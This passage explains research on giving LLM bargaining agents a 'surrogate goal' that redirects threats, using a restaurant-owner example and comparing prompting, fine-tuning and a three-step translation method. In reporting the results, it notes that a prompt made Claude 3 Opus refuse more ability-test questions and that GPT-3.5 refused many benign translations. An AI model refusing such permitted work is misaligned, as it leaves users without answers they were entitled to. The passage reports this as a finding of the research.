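The remaining method is meant to leave an agent's bargaining strength unchanged. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) apply it to threats. In one of their scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a place in its business directory.

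A surrogate goal is an extra goal that David gives his agent to draw the threat away from his business. The agent should care as much about ScamCo burning its own money as about ScamCo spending that money on rumours. ScamCo can then say, "Buy the listing or we burn $1,000," and be as likely to succeed as if it had threatened to spread rumours.

To see who gains, suppose the listing costs $2,000, spreading the rumours would cost ScamCo $1,000, and the damage from them would cost David $10,000. Suppose also that his agent gives in 40% of the time and that ScamCo always carries out its threat when the agent refuses.

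| | Threat to spread rumours | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| David's average loss | $6,800 | $800 |
| ScamCo's average gain | $200 | $200 |

ScamCo is no worse off, so it has no reason to resist the change. An agent that refused every threat might protect David better, but only if ScamCo believed in the policy and stopped making threats. Otherwise, David would suffer the rumours every time ScamCo made a threat.

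Oesterheld and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent this surrogate goal. One was to explain it in a prompt. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on threats to burn money, paired in some versions with replies written for the matching ordinary threat. In a third, the model first checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model translated the threat into the ordinary one and answered the translation in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals.

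They tested whether the agent gave in to each surrogate threat as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one, using 101 scenarios and 20 answers to each version. With so few answers, chance alone makes two identical agents look different. If both gave in half the time, the squared difference between their observed rates would average 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted the expected noise:

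(difference in observed rates)² − s₁²/n − s₂²/n

where s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances of the two sets of answers and n is 20.

They also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat. For instance, an agent with a badly implemented goal might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Typical change where there was no threat |
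|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, but the prompt altered them. The prompt sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some ability tests too, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because a message with no surrogate threat goes to the model as if the surrogate goal didn't exist. With this method, however, GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

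The agents could respond to a harmless threat as if it were serious while staying as firm as usual. It is less certain that this would benefit their principals, because the experiment had no live opponent. GPT-4 generated the threat scenarios, the researchers filtered and corrected them, and the agent could only give in or refuse. The researchers suggest that future work measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

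A live opponent might well threaten more often. Spreading rumours could get ScamCo sued, while burning its own cash probably wouldn't, so the second threat is less risky to make even though both cost the same $1,000. In 69 of the 101 scenarios, carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral, and some people who would balk at that might be willing to burn money. With the figures above, David loses $800 on average to each new threat of this kind. He would still gain overall unless the number of threats rose more than eightfold.

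ScamCo also has to believe that the agent cares about the money. Once ScamCo has switched to threatening its own money, David will be tempted to make his agent stop caring and refuse. If ScamCo expects that, it will go back to threatening David with rumours. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to ordinary threats, which would give ScamCo a reason to switch. But that changes how the agent bargains with everyone, including a threatener who has never heard of surrogate goals and carries out the original threat.
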